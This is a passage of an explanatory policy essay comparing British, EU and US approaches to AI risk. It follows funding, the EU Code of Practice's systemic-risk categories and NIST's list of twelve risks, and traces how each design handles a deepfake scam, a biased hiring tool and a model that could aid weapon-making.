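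Outside groups have sometimes uncovered problems that regulators had not. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of a program that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to help choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. The assessment found that people's chances of being selected varied with their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a charity, had obtained the document through a freedom of information request. The department said that staff made the final decisions, but Dutch officials had also made the decisions about families whom a model had picked out.

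Expert witnesses told the human rights committee in late 2025 that Britain's approach to AI would fail to protect people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness said ministers had described their promised AI bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". If so, the bill would have strengthened the work on future models, which already had most of the money.

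### Britain in 2026

Kyle had told Parliament that his department was handling bias, but the UK government abolished that department in July 2026. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, near the prime minister, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing ministry. It did not specify where the fairness and assurance work would go. Two weeks later MPs complained that it was still unclear where the department's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

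One weakness of dividing risks between institutions is that work on some risks can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Ministers had to decide where to place the institute because it had a name, a chair and a budget line, but work on bias was scattered among small programmes that could lapse unnoticed.

Most of the money announced that autumn was for the catastrophe domains. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an extra £120 million for the institute, about seven times the EHRC's annual budget. It also promised £165 million to guard against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. None of these four security measures was about discrimination. Research on how AI will change jobs was to get £10 million a year.

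OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In 2024 the Lords asked for stronger rules to protect the institute and its parent department from capture by industry. The laboratory and the institute are separate bodies, but large gifts from companies whose models the government tests are still a good reason to want those rules.

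Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister, then asked other countries to agree on similar priorities. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four guardrails:

- People can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
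- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of the guardrails mentions fraud, deepfakes, discrimination or lost jobs, though some could cover them. Scammers are bad actors, and a developer could report a biased product as an incident if governments define "incident" broadly enough. But the plan focuses mainly on the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction, and negotiators usually work on what the text mentions.

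Burnham did mention one recent harm, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that officials suspected AI tools had made possible. The prime minister ordered an urgent investigation. Nobody had announced a similar investigation after the department found bias in its own fraud program.

The compact would come before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So for now, Britain's priorities show mainly in its spending. The government can ask AI companies to cooperate with the institute but has no general power to make them.

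### The EU's two levels of duty

The European Union gave its ranking of AI risks legal force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act describes the duties of these models' makers only broadly, so the European Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, whose roles in other official assessments critics have noticed, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk.

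The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. A model maker that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks for each of its most capable models: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

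Signatories must also list any risks beyond the Code's four named ones that their model might pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and those get the same full treatment as the four named risks.

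Discrimination may have trouble qualifying as a systemic risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely. Biased hiring can easily meet the second and third conditions. But simple programs discriminate too, so a company that wants to leave discrimination out of its assessment can plausibly argue that the risk is not specific to advanced AI.

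The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale illegal discrimination among six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks for "potential consideration". The final version partly reversed that change by requiring companies to follow a process for identifying other risks, though it left most of the judgement to them.

Rights groups objected to the third draft. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the draft made protection of fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, saying the text did too little to protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested. The Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights, and they thought the drafters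 were changing a law that only legislators could change.

The drafters replied that other parts of the AI Act cover these harms. This was a serious answer, because whether a model discriminates in hiring depends on the job, the instructions and what the employer does with the score, as Coefficient's experiment showed. The Act puts duties on the makers and users of hiring software, who know more about these details than the company that trained the underlying model. Makers of general-purpose models must also record any methods they used to detect bias in their training data and show the record to the authorities on request.

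However, a thousand hiring products may use the same model, and a fault in it would affect them all. Each product's maker would have to find the fault separately, without seeing how the model was trained. Correcting it once in the model would often take less work, so there is a case for placing duties on both the model's developer and the product makers.

The Code's drafters were relying on the duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027, which also weakens the drafters' answer. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on ordinary equality and data protection law. The drafters could not have prevented the delay, but it shows the danger of leaving a harm out of one rule because another rule is on its way.

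### The American list of twelve

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried not to rank the risks at all. In July 2024 it published a profile of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, as a companion to its general guide to managing AI risk. The profile describes twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, or confident false answers
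- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, such as trusting a system too much
- information integrity, including disinformation
- information security, including cyberattacks
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults in parts bought from others

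NIST lists the risks alphabetically, so the entry on weapons coming first does not mean that NIST considered them the worst. NIST suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with the risks, and each organisation decides which ones suit its products and how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST still had to choose which risks to include in its flat list. It left out speculative risks from future systems and kept to those with existing evidence, so loss of control has no entry. It was also cautious about CBRN weapons, citing early studies that found little marginal risk. The environment, privacy, bias and intellectual property all have entries, so the list is closer to the critics' view of AI risk than either the British or the European design.

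It is also the weakest of the three, because nobody has to follow it. The profile has outlasted the Biden executive order that commissioned it, but in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the guide the profile belongs to.

### One scam, one rejection and one weapon

Following three cases through each design makes the designs easier to compare. The table covers only arrangements made for AI, not general laws against fraud, discrimination and terrorism.

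| Case | Britain's institutions | EU Code and AI Act | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scam | The institute's criminal misuse team can study it | Makers of the largest models consider whether it is systemic | Falls under several entries; advice only |
| Biased hiring tool | Outside the institute's focus; left to other regulators | Considered for the model; duties on the tool from December 2027 | Has its own entry; advice only |
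| Model that could aid a weapon maker | The institute tests it if the company cooperates | Every signatory must assess and limit the risk | Has its own entry; advice only |

Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice and persuades her father to send £8,000 for bail. In Britain, the institute might learn from such cases how criminals use AI, but it won't get his money back. His bank will probably refund him under a rule that took effect in October 2024. It requires payment firms to refund most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, whether or not the caller used AI.

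The EU Code would do little for this victim. Its entry on manipulation covers influencing large populations or important decision-makers, and a voice-cloning program may be far too small to count as a model with systemic risk. The AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but a scammer will ignore that rule, along with NIST's advice on marking AI-generated content. All three designs concentrate on AI developers, while the victim's most effective protection comes from banking rules.

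The woman whom a hiring program rejects because of her age is worse off. The institute in Britain will not investigate her case, and the EHRC might support her if she could show what happened, but she probably can't. Under the EU Act, the tool's maker will eventually have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, which would help her even if she never suspected anything. On paper, the European design is the best of the three for her, but it will differ little from the others until December 2027.

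An American employer could follow or ignore NIST's advice to test its hiring software. A rejected applicant could sue, as Derek Mobley did. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, which is how most biased software discriminates.

Narrowing the British gap would not be very expensive. The AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, the software it uses to test models. The EHRC could use it to check whether popular chatbots rank older applicants lower, if it could pay a few engineers to run the tests and lawyers to act on the results.

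In the weapon case, the model can give a trained biologist real help with making a dangerous virus. Britain is probably best at discovering this, since its institute has access to some models before release and can consult people who know government secrets. But the institute cannot stop the company from releasing the model. The EU can punish a company that ignores the danger, but it relies heavily on the company's own tests to find the danger. In the United States, a federal centre tests models for such dangers under voluntary agreements, so the government does not treat the twelve risks on NIST's list equally in its testing, even though the list gives them equal status.

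Weapon risks therefore get dedicated attention in all three places, while biased hiring tools are mostly left to another body or a later rule. That approach is reasonable when the body has staff and the rule takes effect on time, but the budget of Britain's equality regulator has stayed frozen and the EU has postponed its rule.
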